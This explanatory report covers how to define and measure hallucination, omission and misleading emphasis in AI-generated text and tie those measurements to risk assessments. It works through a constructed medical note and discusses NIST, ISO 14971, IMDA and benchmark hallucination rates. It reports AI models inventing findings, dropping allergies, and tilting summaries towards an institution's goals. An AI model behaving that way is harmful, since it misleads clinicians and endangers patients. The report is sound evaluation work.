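# Measuring hallucination, omission and misleading emphasis in generative AI outputs against a risk assessment

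## What are hallucination, omission and misemphasis?

Generative AI systems produce new text, images or sound in response to a request. Those that write text, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. Doctors use them to write up consultations, and other people use them to summarise news, search government guidance and answer questions. Their output nearly always reads well, whether or not it is correct.

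Three kinds of error in AI-generated text can harm people who rely on it. A *hallucination* is a claim that is false or that is not supported by the source, meaning the document, transcript or record the output should be based on. An *omission* is available information that the reader needs for the task but the output leaves out. *Misemphasis* is harder to spot. Each statement is true, but its prominence, order, wording or certainty leads the reader to a wrong conclusion.

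An organisation that tests a system before release has to count these errors, so the definitions must be precise enough that two people checking the same output count the same errors. The organisation uses its risk assessment, the document that sets out who could be hurt and how, to decide which errors are worth counting.

### A constructed consultation note

In this invented example, a patient talks to a doctor, software transcribes the conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into a note for the medical record. The conversation contains ten facts.

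| Fact in the consultation | Place in the AI note |
|---|---|
| Age 58, with type 2 diabetes | 2nd |
| Takes metformin, a diabetes drug | 3rd |
| Allergic to penicillin | missing |
| Cough for three weeks | 4th |
| Coughed up blood once | 8th |
| No fever | 5th |
| Smoked for 30 years | missing |
| Chest X-ray ordered | 7th |
| Low mood since a bereavement | missing |
| Question about travel vaccines | 1st |

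The note reads: "Asks about travel vaccines. Age 58, type 2 diabetes. Takes metformin. Cough for three weeks. No fever. Chest clear on examination. Chest X-ray ordered. Coughed up blood once."

The note contains eight claims, and the sixth, about the examination, matches nothing in the transcript. The note omits the allergy, the smoking and the low mood. Coughing up blood can be a sign of lung cancer in a 58-year-old long-term smoker, but the note lists it last, seven places after the travel vaccines. A colleague skimming the note would probably think the patient was a diabetic with an ordinary cough.

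### Truth and support

The claim that the chest was clear may well be true, since the doctor could have listened to the patient's lungs without remarking on it, but the transcript does not support it. Researchers call the truth of a claim its factual accuracy, and its support in the source its groundedness, or faithfulness. A claim can also be faithful but false. If the patient had given the doctor the wrong drug name, a faithful note would repeat the mistake.

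*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses Sherlock Holmes to show how definitions of hallucination differ. A model is given a passage that says Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might call it correct.

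According to Liu and colleagues, researchers in machine translation first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the original text, and researchers in summarisation then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if it was factually correct. As models improved, people increasingly used it to mean a false statement. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a claim that the capital of Saudi Arabia is Dammam.

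The older sense covers two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a news article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations and the summary says it beat them. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither confirms nor contradicts, as "chest clear on examination" does. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of hallucination across many tasks, manually examined 100 hallucinated statements in summaries from the more capable models it tested. It attributed 83% to mishandling of the supplied text and 17% to facts brought in from outside. Those models are now old, but the result is evidence against the idea that hallucination is mostly invention.

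Liu and colleagues want every test to specify in advance what counts as the truth, how much of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. Each claim is then classed as true, false or unknown, and only a false one makes the output a hallucination. The examination finding is awkward for this scheme because it would be classed as unknown, unless the tester had stipulated that the transcript was a complete record of the visit. For a medical record, the older and stricter rule seems better, since a finding that nobody reported should not be in the notes even if it happens to be true. When a chatbot answers a general question from memory, there is no source document to check against, so "hallucination" can only mean a false claim. Both senses are therefore worth keeping, provided that anyone who reports a hallucination rate states which one it measures.

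### Splitting an output into claims

A long answer can contain thirty correct claims and one false one, so a single verdict on the whole answer is of little use. The usual method is to break the text into simple claims, each a statement that a person can check by itself, then find the relevant evidence for each claim and judge it separately. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes this method as "decompose-then-verify".

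Splitting the text into claims can introduce errors. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "it was ordered this morning" should become "the X-ray was ordered this morning". Together, the claims have to cover the whole text, or a false statement can go uncounted. They also have to keep their hedges, because "the cough is viral" and "the cough is probably viral" are different claims, which Liu and colleagues warn against merging.

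Some sentences, such as the examples and hypotheticals that *DecMetrics* (2025) points to, contain nothing to check. Treating them as assertions can unfairly lower a model's score. For example, if a tester carelessly splits the sentence "if the X-ray is clear, no follow-up is needed" into separate claims, one of them will be "the X-ray is clear". The note never claimed this, but the model is marked down for a hallucination.

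Claims have no natural size either. In the constructed note, age and diabetes count as one item. Separating them would give nine claims instead of eight, and eleven facts in the consultation instead of ten. Either count is acceptable if the tester chooses it before scoring and uses it for every system being compared.

### What counts as missing

A summary is supposed to leave things out. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in financial analysis, treats summarising as selection rather than neutral compression. What counts as an omission therefore depends on what the reader needs. The patient's low mood matters a good deal to the family doctor who sees the patient next month, but much less to the radiologist reading the X-ray.

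*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues, 2025) defines an omission partly by what the reader needs. The researchers had models write the instructions that patients take home from hospital. They counted information as omitted if it was clinically important, necessary for safe care, and in the physician's version but not the model's. In one case, the physician had listed changes to six drugs, including the blood thinner warfarin, and one model's instructions contained no medication information.

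The models worked from the full discharge summary, but the researchers defined both omission and hallucination against the physician's shorter instructions. When a model mentioned Valium, they counted it as a hallucination because the physician's instructions did not include it. Under their definition, it would count as one even if the discharge summary mentioned Valium. An expert's reference text is one person's selection from the source, so a test that treats it as the source will sometimes mark a supported fact as a hallucination.

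When there is no document to compare an answer with, omission has to be defined against something else. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), on mental health chatbots, defines it against the question, so an answer that skips a key part of a multi-part question has an omission.

### True statements, wrong impression

Misemphasis has no standard name, but there are related terms. Communication researchers use "framing" for the angle from which a text presents its facts. Critics of medical papers use "spin" for wording that makes results look better than they are. "Salience" is how much a piece of information stands out, or ought to.

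*Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) compares two one-sentence summaries of the same news story. The human-written summary reports a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. The model's summary opens by describing a country hit by a growing scandal. Both can fit the facts, but they would give readers rather different ideas of how serious the matter was.

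*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) lists five ways a text can mislead with true facts: which facts it includes, how much space it gives each one, which it puts first, whether it keeps the numbers, and how its wording makes the facts seem. For example, calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" keeps the number but makes it seem small. The first of the five is omission, and the other four are misemphasis.

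Their experiment gives a reason to treat omission and misemphasis separately. In each of 160 scenarios, a model received three favourable and three adverse facts about a decision and wrote a neutral summary. It then wrote another on behalf of an institution with an interest in the outcome, such as a university that wanted more students to enrol. Across 12 model configurations, the institutional goal rarely changed which facts appeared, but it moved favourable facts earlier and tilted the wording towards the goal. A test that looked only for missing facts would have passed nearly all of these summaries. However, six short facts are easy to fit into a summary, and summaries of a 40-minute consultation would probably omit more.

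Giannouris and colleagues study distortion that follows from a goal, but misemphasis does not require one. The order of the constructed note misleads by playing down the blood, even though nobody asked for that.

A change in certainty can count as both hallucination and misemphasis. If a doctor calls a cough "probably viral" and the note has only "viral", the error is a hallucination because the source does not support the stronger claim, but it is also misemphasis because a plausible fact is given the wrong weight. A test plan should assign such cases to one category to avoid counting them twice.

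### How usage varies

The US standards agency NIST avoids the word hallucination. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses "confabulation" for false content that a system presents with confidence, and extends it to output that diverges from the input or contradicts what came earlier. It treats "hallucination" and "fabrication" as colloquial names, and notes the objection that they attribute human characteristics to software. (Confabulation, a clinical term for false memories that a patient sincerely reports, is hardly free of that problem.)

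Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" far more narrowly, to mean a confident wrong answer that persists however the question is reworded. Such persistence suggests that the model lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it. If some rewording produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. They also exclude answers that express doubt, which few other researchers do consistently. They audited hallucination papers from five major conferences and found that 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but four said that their own work had separated them.

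Other definitions include omission. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, list "Information Omission" among 11 types of hallucination. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) uses the term "omission hallucination" when a model is shown a picture of a person holding a spoon and answers that there is no spoon, which is a false claim under the definitions above. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, use the broadest definition, counting any misleading medical content, which would include misemphasis. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, count hallucinations and omissions separately. Two published "hallucination rates" may therefore measure almost entirely different errors, and a system with a low rate may still leave out a patient's allergies.

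Some definitions also mix the error with the harm it causes. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* divides medical hallucination into seven categories, one of which is harmful or unsafe recommendations. This category describes a consequence that a false claim, an omission or a badly placed fact could each produce.

Errors and harm need separate counts because more errors do not always mean more harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* looked at 100 hospital visits and found both hallucinations and omissions, but the average error had a low potential for harm. One wrong word can be more serious than many such errors. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, describe a summary that changed a patient's severe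 narrowing of a heart valve to moderate. How bad an error is and how likely it is to hurt someone should be assessed after the errors are counted.

### Why models make these errors, and why readers miss them

A language model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. NIST attributes confabulation to the model's design, because the model generates text that is statistically likely given its training data, and such text is often but not always accurate. For example, clinical notes about a cough commonly include a line on the chest examination, so "Chest clear on examination" is a likely next line even if nobody examined the chest.

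Training may make hallucination worse. Liu and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues' view that the later stages of training grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing than by abstaining. Liu and colleagues accept that better calibration would help, but point out that a model with a wrong picture of the situation will still fail at the task after it has learned to express uncertainty.

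Omission and misemphasis come more from selection. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had models summarise texts at set lengths and checked which questions the summaries could still answer. The models' selections were highly consistent and largely similar across models, but they matched human judgments of importance only weakly. If that still holds for newer models, asking a second model to look for gaps may not help much, since it could well overlook the same things.

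Some omissions happen because records are too long for the tool to process in full. The tool that Kahl and colleagues studied could handle only 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) of input and output combined, though current models can handle far more. But the tool also left out facts from notes it had processed, such as a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant.

Ten physicians commented on 147 of that tool's summaries. They flagged missing information 46 times and hallucinated or otherwise erroneous information five times. The tool ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. Kahl and colleagues add that missing information is harder to detect than hallucination, so the count of missing information would be the more serious undercount.

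In the constructed note, the false claim is on the page, so a doctor who reads "chest clear on examination" can remember not having listened to the chest. Nothing on the page prompts the doctor to notice the missing allergy, and the doctor would have to recall the conversation or go back through the transcript to find it. A paper form with a box for allergies would make the omission conspicuous because the box would be empty, but fluent prose doesn't show that anything is missing.

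Kim, Jeong and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, for a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy. A pharmacist with those notes could catch the mistake. A doctor relying on the constructed note could prescribe the same drug in good faith, because nothing in that note would contradict the prescription.

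## How does a risk assessment decide what to measure?

A consultation note can go wrong in hundreds of ways, most of which would hurt nobody. An organisation writes a risk assessment before testing so that its testers focus on errors that could harm a patient, such as a missing penicillin allergy, rather than on errors like a misspelled street name.

The assessment consists mainly of harm scenarios, each describing a possible error, who it could hurt and how. One scenario for the constructed note might read: "The note leaves out a penicillin allergy. A doctor relies on the note and prescribes amoxicillin, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction." The patient is at risk here but isn't the person using the system, which is often the case.

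For each scenario, the assessors estimate how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, because NIST defines risk as a combination of the two. They list the safeguards, such as the doctor's review of the note or the pharmacist's check of the prescription. The risk that remains after the safeguards is the residual risk, and somebody senior has to decide whether the organisation will accept it.

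The severity of harm depends on the patient as well as the error. *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices*, a review of how manufacturers manage risk, gives the example of a faulty insulin pump, which has different consequences for a newly diagnosed diabetic with poor control than for an experienced patient whose blood sugar is stable. Allergies also vary in severity, since one patient may have had a mild rash as a child while another stopped breathing. The assessors must therefore write the scenario for a particular kind of patient or assume the worst case.

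### The UK toolkit: scores from 1 to 5

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is for teams that design, buy or run AI systems in the public sector. A team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood, then multiplies the two scores. The team compares the risk with the department's risk appetite, on a scale from "averse" to "eager", and decides whether to avoid the risk, limit it, transfer it to someone else or accept it.

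Multiplying the severity and likelihood scores is easy, but it can make very different risks look equal. A highly unlikely death scores 5 × 1, and a delay of a few minutes that happens almost every day scores 1 × 5. The government lets teams weight the scores, so a hospital could correct for this.

The hospital would also have to write its own impact scale. In the government's table, the "catastrophic" level for the public includes delays of more than 24 hours, a rise of more than 8% in complaints and costs of more than £100,000. The table has no line for injury or death, although the toolkit elsewhere prompts teams to consider physical and mental well-being. Complaints are an especially poor guide to omissions, because patients rarely complain about a fact they don't know is missing.

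For hallucination, the toolkit suggests a policy that end users check AI-generated content for accuracy. The government rightly classes this as "transference". A colleague who opens the note a month later, with no memory of the consultation, would have to check it against the transcript, if anyone kept one.

### Singapore's Starter Kit: start from the uses

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), in which testers start by listing a system's common uses. They then check which of five risks apply to each use and decide which risks are material. The five are hallucination and inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to prompts meant to defeat the system's safeguards.

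IMDA's example is a medical chatbot with two uses. When the chatbot summarises a patient's history, it may miss key information or invent a condition. When it advises on how urgently someone needs care (triage), it may misjudge the symptoms and suggest the wrong treatment, or systematically recommend less care for some groups of patients. IMDA is less concerned about data leaks here because only staff use the chatbot. Because the two uses can fail in different ways, the chatbot needs at least two sets of tests, and a single accuracy figure would be hard to interpret.

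The method also works outside medicine. IMDA describes CREX, a start-up whose platform turns invoices and electricity bills into carbon reports for hotels. CREX's main concern was incorrect emissions figures, ahead of data leaks and attempts to trick the platform into reporting zero emissions.

IMDA suggests that teams that want to score likelihood consider whether a person meaningfully oversees the output, and whether the system produces too much for anyone to review thoroughly. These are good factors to include because they lead assessors to investigate human review. A doctor who signs five AI-written notes a day may read them all closely, but one who signs fifty probably won't. An assessor who lowers the likelihood score because "a clinician checks every note" should have evidence that clinicians catch the error in question.

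Misemphasis is not among IMDA's five risks. The buried mention of coughed-up blood fits poorly under "inaccuracy", because the statement is accurate. A NIST glossary comes a little closer, with a category for outputs that users may perceive as confident, persuasive or non-forthcoming. A team that works only from IMDA's list might never write a scenario about emphasis, and so have no reason to test for it.

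### ISO 14971: two probabilities

Medical device manufacturers have a more developed way to think about the gap between an error and an injury. ISO 14971, *Medical devices* (2019), is the international standard for managing the risks of such devices, including software. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard.

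These definitions do not fit information neatly. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, points out that incorrect information cannot injure anyone directly but can be one link in a chain of causes. For example, a note that omits a patient's allergy does no harm until somebody uses it to prescribe.

An annex to the standard therefore splits the probability of harm, P, into two parts:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. A column in Outsourced Pharma (2021) describes the common mistake of assuming that a hazardous situation always leads to harm, which amounts to setting P2 at 1.

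*Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* (Haimerl and Reich, 2025) applies the split between P1 and P2 to software that sorts patients into those with and without a disease. It treats a missed cancer as the hazardous situation, so the rate of missed cancers gives P1, the probability that the hazardous situation occurs. P2, the probability that the situation leads to harm, depends on how the disease develops and on whether another test or a later treatment limits the damage.

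The same approach works for the consultation note. Testing the software's output can estimate P1, the probability that a note omits an allergy. P2 is the probability that the omission then leads to a reaction, which depends on whether a doctor prescribes from the note, whether the drug is a penicillin, whether the pharmacist notices and whether the patient reacts. Testing the software alone cannot estimate P2. If 1 note in 100 omitted an allergy and 1 in 500 of those omissions led to a reaction, the probability of harm would be 1 in 50,000 per note.

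In *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), an exchange on a professional forum, O'Leary calls the split "pedagogical and not practical" and points out that the annex is only informative and creates no requirements. P2 will often be a guess, but even a rough P2 helps a team decide what to measure. An invented penicillin allergy may be as common as a missing one, but it usually leads to a different antibiotic, while a missing one can lead to a severe reaction. A team with time for only one test should test for missing allergies.

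ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but lets them choose the levels. Haimerl and Reich reproduce an example scale from ISO's guidance, which looks very different from the UK government's scale.

| Level | UK government | ISO example, from Haimerl and Reich |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Almost certain: over 80% | Frequent: 1 in 1,000 or more |
| | Likely: 50% to 80% | Probable: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
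| | Possible: 20% to 50% | Occasional: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| | Unlikely: 5% to 20% | Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Lowest | Rare: under 5% | Improbable: anything rarer |

A 1 in 100 probability is "rare" on the UK scale but "frequent" on the ISO scale. The UK bands are too coarse for errors that can kill, because they give 1 in 25 and 1 in a million the same score. They also don't specify a time period or number of uses, so a fault that affects 1% of notes could be "rare" for one note and "almost certain" over a day of 1,000 notes.

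Researchers seldom apply this thinking to their metrics. Haimerl and Reich reviewed 30 papers, published in the year to November 2022, on medical software that sorts cases into two groups. At most three used a measure that took risk into account, and those three were about predicting risk. The rest counted errors without weighting them by their consequences. The sample is small and predates most medical use of generative AI, but an unweighted count is still the easiest to report.

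Manufacturers of generative tools have less official help than other manufacturers. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026) gives new guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, but it explicitly excludes large language models and generative AI.

### Mapping before measuring

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its AI Risk Management Framework, links testing directly to risk assessment. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In the map function, an organisation describes the intended uses and the people affected, and records the likelihood and size of each impact, using past uses and incident reports where it can. In the measure function, it chooses metrics for the mapped risks, starting with the most significant, and documents any risk it will not or cannot measure.

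NIST also allows organisations to perform the functions in any order, though it expects most to map before they measure. The usual order is the better one. A team that starts with a metric, perhaps because the metric came with its testing software, will be tempted to write an assessment around whatever that metric can detect. (NIST is revising the framework, so the details may change.)

### From a scenario to a test

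Turning a scenario into a test takes five steps. The first is to name the specific error that would cause the harm, such as "the note omits a drug allergy". "The note is inaccurate" would be too vague to test.

The second step is to define the error so that two raters agree. For example, they need to agree on whether "penicillin doesn't suit me" counts as an allergy, and whether writing "allergies discussed" in the note without naming the drug counts as reporting it. Two people can label the same fifty notes separately, compare their answers and rewrite the definition wherever they disagree.

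The next step is to choose a metric, and its denominator matters as much as the count. If one patient in ten mentions an allergy, a system that misses half of those allergies will omit an allergy from only 5% of its notes. Dividing the omissions by the number of allergies mentioned gives a more informative figure of 50%.

The fourth step is to choose test cases that could trigger the error. A system can't omit an allergy that never came up in the conversation, so if one consultation in ten mentions an allergy, 100 ordinary consultations would offer only about ten chances to fail. Testers can add consultations with allergies, especially ones where the patient mentions the allergy in passing or corrects an earlier answer. The error rate in these deliberately difficult cases won't be the rate in normal use, so testers need to report the two rates separately.

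The last step is to fix the threshold before anyone sees the results. IMDA says this order makes people think explicitly about what is acceptable and stops them from changing the threshold to suit the results. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for the UK public sector, likewise has projects set the maximum acceptable error rate during the planning phase.

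The table applies the steps to four scenarios. The first three are about the note-writing software, and the last is about a chatbot that gives triage advice. The thresholds are placeholders.

| Harm scenario | Error, as defined for raters | Metric | Test cases | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented finding: the note reports a clear chest, so the next doctor does not examine it and misses a serious illness | The note contains an examination result that nobody mentions in the transcript | Share of notes with at least one such result | Consultations about coughs, stomach pain and sore joints in which nobody mentions an examination | 1 in 200 notes |
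| Missing allergy: a doctor prescribes amoxicillin from the note, and the patient has a severe reaction | The patient or doctor mentions a drug allergy, and the note does not name the drug | Missed allergies divided by allergies mentioned | Allergies mentioned in passing, early in a long conversation, or as a correction | 1 in 1,000 allergies |
| Buried warning sign: a colleague skims the note, misses the coughed-up blood and does not refer the patient | A symptom on a list agreed by clinicians is in the note but not in its first three sentences | Share of reported warning signs that appear later than that | Consultations in which the patient mentions one warning sign among several routine matters | 1 in 100 warning signs |
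| Contradictory advice: two people describe the same chest pain, and the chatbot tells one to call an ambulance and the other to wait | Two requests with the same medical facts receive different levels of urgency | Share of matched pairs with different levels | Pairs of requests that differ only in wording, spelling or the user's name | 1 in 500 pairs |

The constructed note contains all three note-writing errors. An overall score would hide how different the errors are, and good results on invented findings could offset missing allergies.

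Two of the definitions miss some cases of the harm they are meant to measure. A note could mention the blood in its first sentence but still play it down, perhaps as "a trace of blood, probably nothing". The test for contradictory advice only detects disagreement, so a chatbot that wrongly told both people to wait would pass. That scenario also needs a check on whether the advice is correct.

IMDA's guidance includes a real test that worked in much the same way. FinMate is an assistant that writes summaries for bank staff who investigate possible money laundering, and an error could lead them to a wrong decision. Resaro, a testing company, ran it on 400 samples, 100 of which had realistic flaws such as missing values and inconsistent numbers. Resaro extracted the facts from each summary and compared them with a reference, focusing on amounts, dates, names and critical instructions. To detect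 hallucination, it used precision, the share of extracted facts that were correct. Precision cannot reveal an omission, because a summary that left out the largest payment could still score 100%.

### Why BERTScore is weak evidence of risk

A team can assess risks carefully and then choose a metric that is largely unrelated to them. The UK government suggests that teams estimate the likelihood of a risk using evidence such as past data, expert judgement, experiments and measures of model quality. The measure it names for language models is BERTScore.

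BERTScore estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. BERTScore then matches each word in the reference text with the most similar word in the output and averages the similarities, which gives recall. Matching each word in the output with the most similar word in the reference and averaging gives precision. The final score is usually 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

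Suppose a doctor prescribes doxycycline because the patient is allergic to penicillin, but the AI note says amoxicillin. The note has 20 words, and the other 19 match the reference. Both drugs are antibiotics and appear in similar sentences, so their similarity might be 0.8. If the other words each score 1, precision and recall are both (19 + 0.8) / 20, and the note scores 0.99. A 200-word note with the same mistake would score 0.999.

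BERTScore can give rarer words more weight, as IMDA mentions, and drug names are fairly rare. If the drug name counted five times as much as any other word, the 20-word note would still score about 0.96. A correct note in different words could easily do worse, since a small loss on every word adds up to more than a moderate loss on one. A team that ranked systems by BERTScore could then prefer the one that prescribed the wrong drug. (The similarity values are invented, but the problem comes from the averaging.)

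A BERTScore of 0.96 also doesn't mean that 4% of notes contain an error, so the score doesn't belong in a table of probability bands. To use it there, a team would have to show that low scores correlate with harmful errors in its own documents.

The measure is useful for detecting that "sofa" and "couch" mean nearly the same thing, which a count of matching words cannot do, and it might reveal that a new version of a system has started to write about something else entirely. But IMDA's first rule for a good metric is that it should directly measure the quality under test, so a test for the wrong drug should check the drug names.

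### What the assessment misses

The constructed note also leaves out the patient's low mood since a bereavement. No row in the table covers this, so software that omitted every mention of depression could pass all four tests. An assessor might have thought of the scenario in which the next doctor fails to ask about suicidal thoughts, but a risk assessment can only include scenarios that occur to the people writing it. NIST acknowledges that some risks of generative AI are unknown and so hard to scope or evaluate.

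A wider range of assessors helps, since a psychiatric nurse would probably have thought of low mood. Part of the testing should also be independent of the scenarios. Clinicians can read a random sample of notes beside the transcripts and mark anything that worries them, without using a checklist. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, serves a similar purpose. IMDA recommends it alongside fixed test sets because the test sets mainly catch failures someone anticipated.

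The results should then change the assessment. Suppose the software does well on the allergy test, but readers notice that it sometimes writes "no known allergies" when nobody has mentioned allergies. The original scenario concerned an omission, but this error is a hallucination. It may well be more dangerous, because a doctor who reads "no known allergies" has less reason to ask the patient than one who finds nothing about allergies. P2 is therefore higher, and the new error needs its own scenario, definition and test.

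Test results can also change the risk estimates. If reviewing doctors catch far fewer missing allergies than the assessors assumed, the estimated residual risk goes up even though the software's error rate stays the same. IMDA accepts that a team may tighten a threshold after testing, or relax it with a proper justification, such as a new safeguard later in the process. Relaxing it is riskier because a team that has just failed its own test has an obvious motive to do so. Someone outside the team should approve any relaxation, and any new safeguard used to justify it should also have to pass a test.

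The UK government suggests reassessing risks after early trial releases and when the underlying model changes, and recommends continuous monitoring once a service is live. Model updates deserve particular attention because they can change error rates even when the system's documentation stays the same.

Some scenarios will have no numerical estimate. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to record the possible consequences when they cannot estimate the probability of harm, and NIST's rule about documenting unmeasured risks has a similar effect. If the hospital decides not to test for missing low mood, its assessment should record that decision so that nobody later treats a good result on allergies as evidence about the rest of the note.

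## How is factual accuracy measured?

Some systems have no transcript or record to check against. A hospital might put a chatbot on its website to answer general questions about medicines, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with a particular blood pressure tablet. To check whether its answers are true, testers in practice have to compare them with reference answers taken from reliable publications.

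### Short answers

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a test of short questions with one right answer each. A grader, usually another language model, marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Haas and colleagues at Google followed SimpleQA with *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a smaller set with fewer wrong reference answers and fewer near-duplicate questions.

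Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs a harder test called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test adds a fourth mark, "partially correct", for an answer that is accurate but not detailed enough. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, the grader would mark "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

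Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Model B gets 80 right, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 8. In the formulas below, c is the number of correct answers, p of partially correct answers, i of incorrect answers, a of abstentions and N of all questions.

| Figure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 60% | 80% |
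| Error rate | i / N | 20% | 12% |
| Error among attempted answers | i / (c + p + i) | 25% | 13% |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | i / (p + i + a) | 50% | 60% |
| Net score (AA-Omniscience) | 100 × (c − i) / N | 40 | 68 |

Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate excludes correct answers from the denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Partial answers are included in the denominator but don't count as errors. If the grader marked ten of Model A's wrong answers as partial instead, the model's rate would fall from 50% to 25%. The difference between a partial and a wrong answer can be small, since the grader is instructed to mark "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is version "1.5.0" of a program.

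Model B has the higher hallucination rate even though it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Model A learned the answers to ten of the questions it now abstains on, it would have 70 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 10 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise to 67% with no extra errors.

A risk assessment normally needs the error rate, because it estimates how often a question leads to a false answer. If 1,000 people a day each asked the hospital's chatbot a question like those in the test, Model A would give 200 false answers and Model B 120. In ISO 14971 terms, the error rate is P1 when the hazardous situation is a patient receiving a false answer.

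The hallucination rate becomes useful when the real questions are harder than the test questions. By definition,

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Suppose patients mostly asked about rare drugs, and each model answered only 40% of their questions correctly. If the hallucination rates stayed the same, Model A would give wrong answers to 30% of the questions and Model B to 36%, so Model A would be the safer choice.

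The error rate among attempted answers matters to a patient deciding whether to trust an answer, but a developer can lower it just by making the model abstain more often. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of ways to reduce hallucination, therefore separates the share of questions answered, the error rate among those answers, and the error rate per question submitted, which is the product of the first two.

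Evaluations need to count abstentions separately. A chatbot that declines to say whether chest pain is urgent makes no false claim, but the patient may still come to harm. *KGHaluBench* (2026) shows the trade-off between hallucination and abstention in two older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more. These hallucination rates are shares of all responses. By Artificial Analysis's formula, they would be about 49% and 96%. GPT-5-Mini, also tested, declined to answer about half the questions.

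Hedged answers don't fit well into any of these categories. Jackson and colleagues have their grader count "I am not aware", followed by two possible names, as an abstention, even when one name is right. Testers also can't rely on hedges to identify guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a patient who trusted every unhedged answer would often be misled.

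### Published rates for 2026

The current version of the test, AA-Omniscience v1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model is given each question once, without web search or other tools. The table draws on two of the company's announcements, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and on its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. "Effort" is the setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

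| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 59% | about 65% to 79% | about 12% to 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | about 48% | about 2% |

(The range for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its rank, since only Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher accuracy.)

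Fable 5.2 is close to Model B in the constructed example. It has the highest net score of any model, but it still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Argon answers fewer than half of the questions correctly, but it gives more than 20 right answers for every wrong one, compared with six or seven for Fable.

The effort setting can greatly change the result. At medium effort, Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% instead of 11%. An organisation that copies a rate into its risk assessment should therefore record the setting and check that its own system will use the same one.

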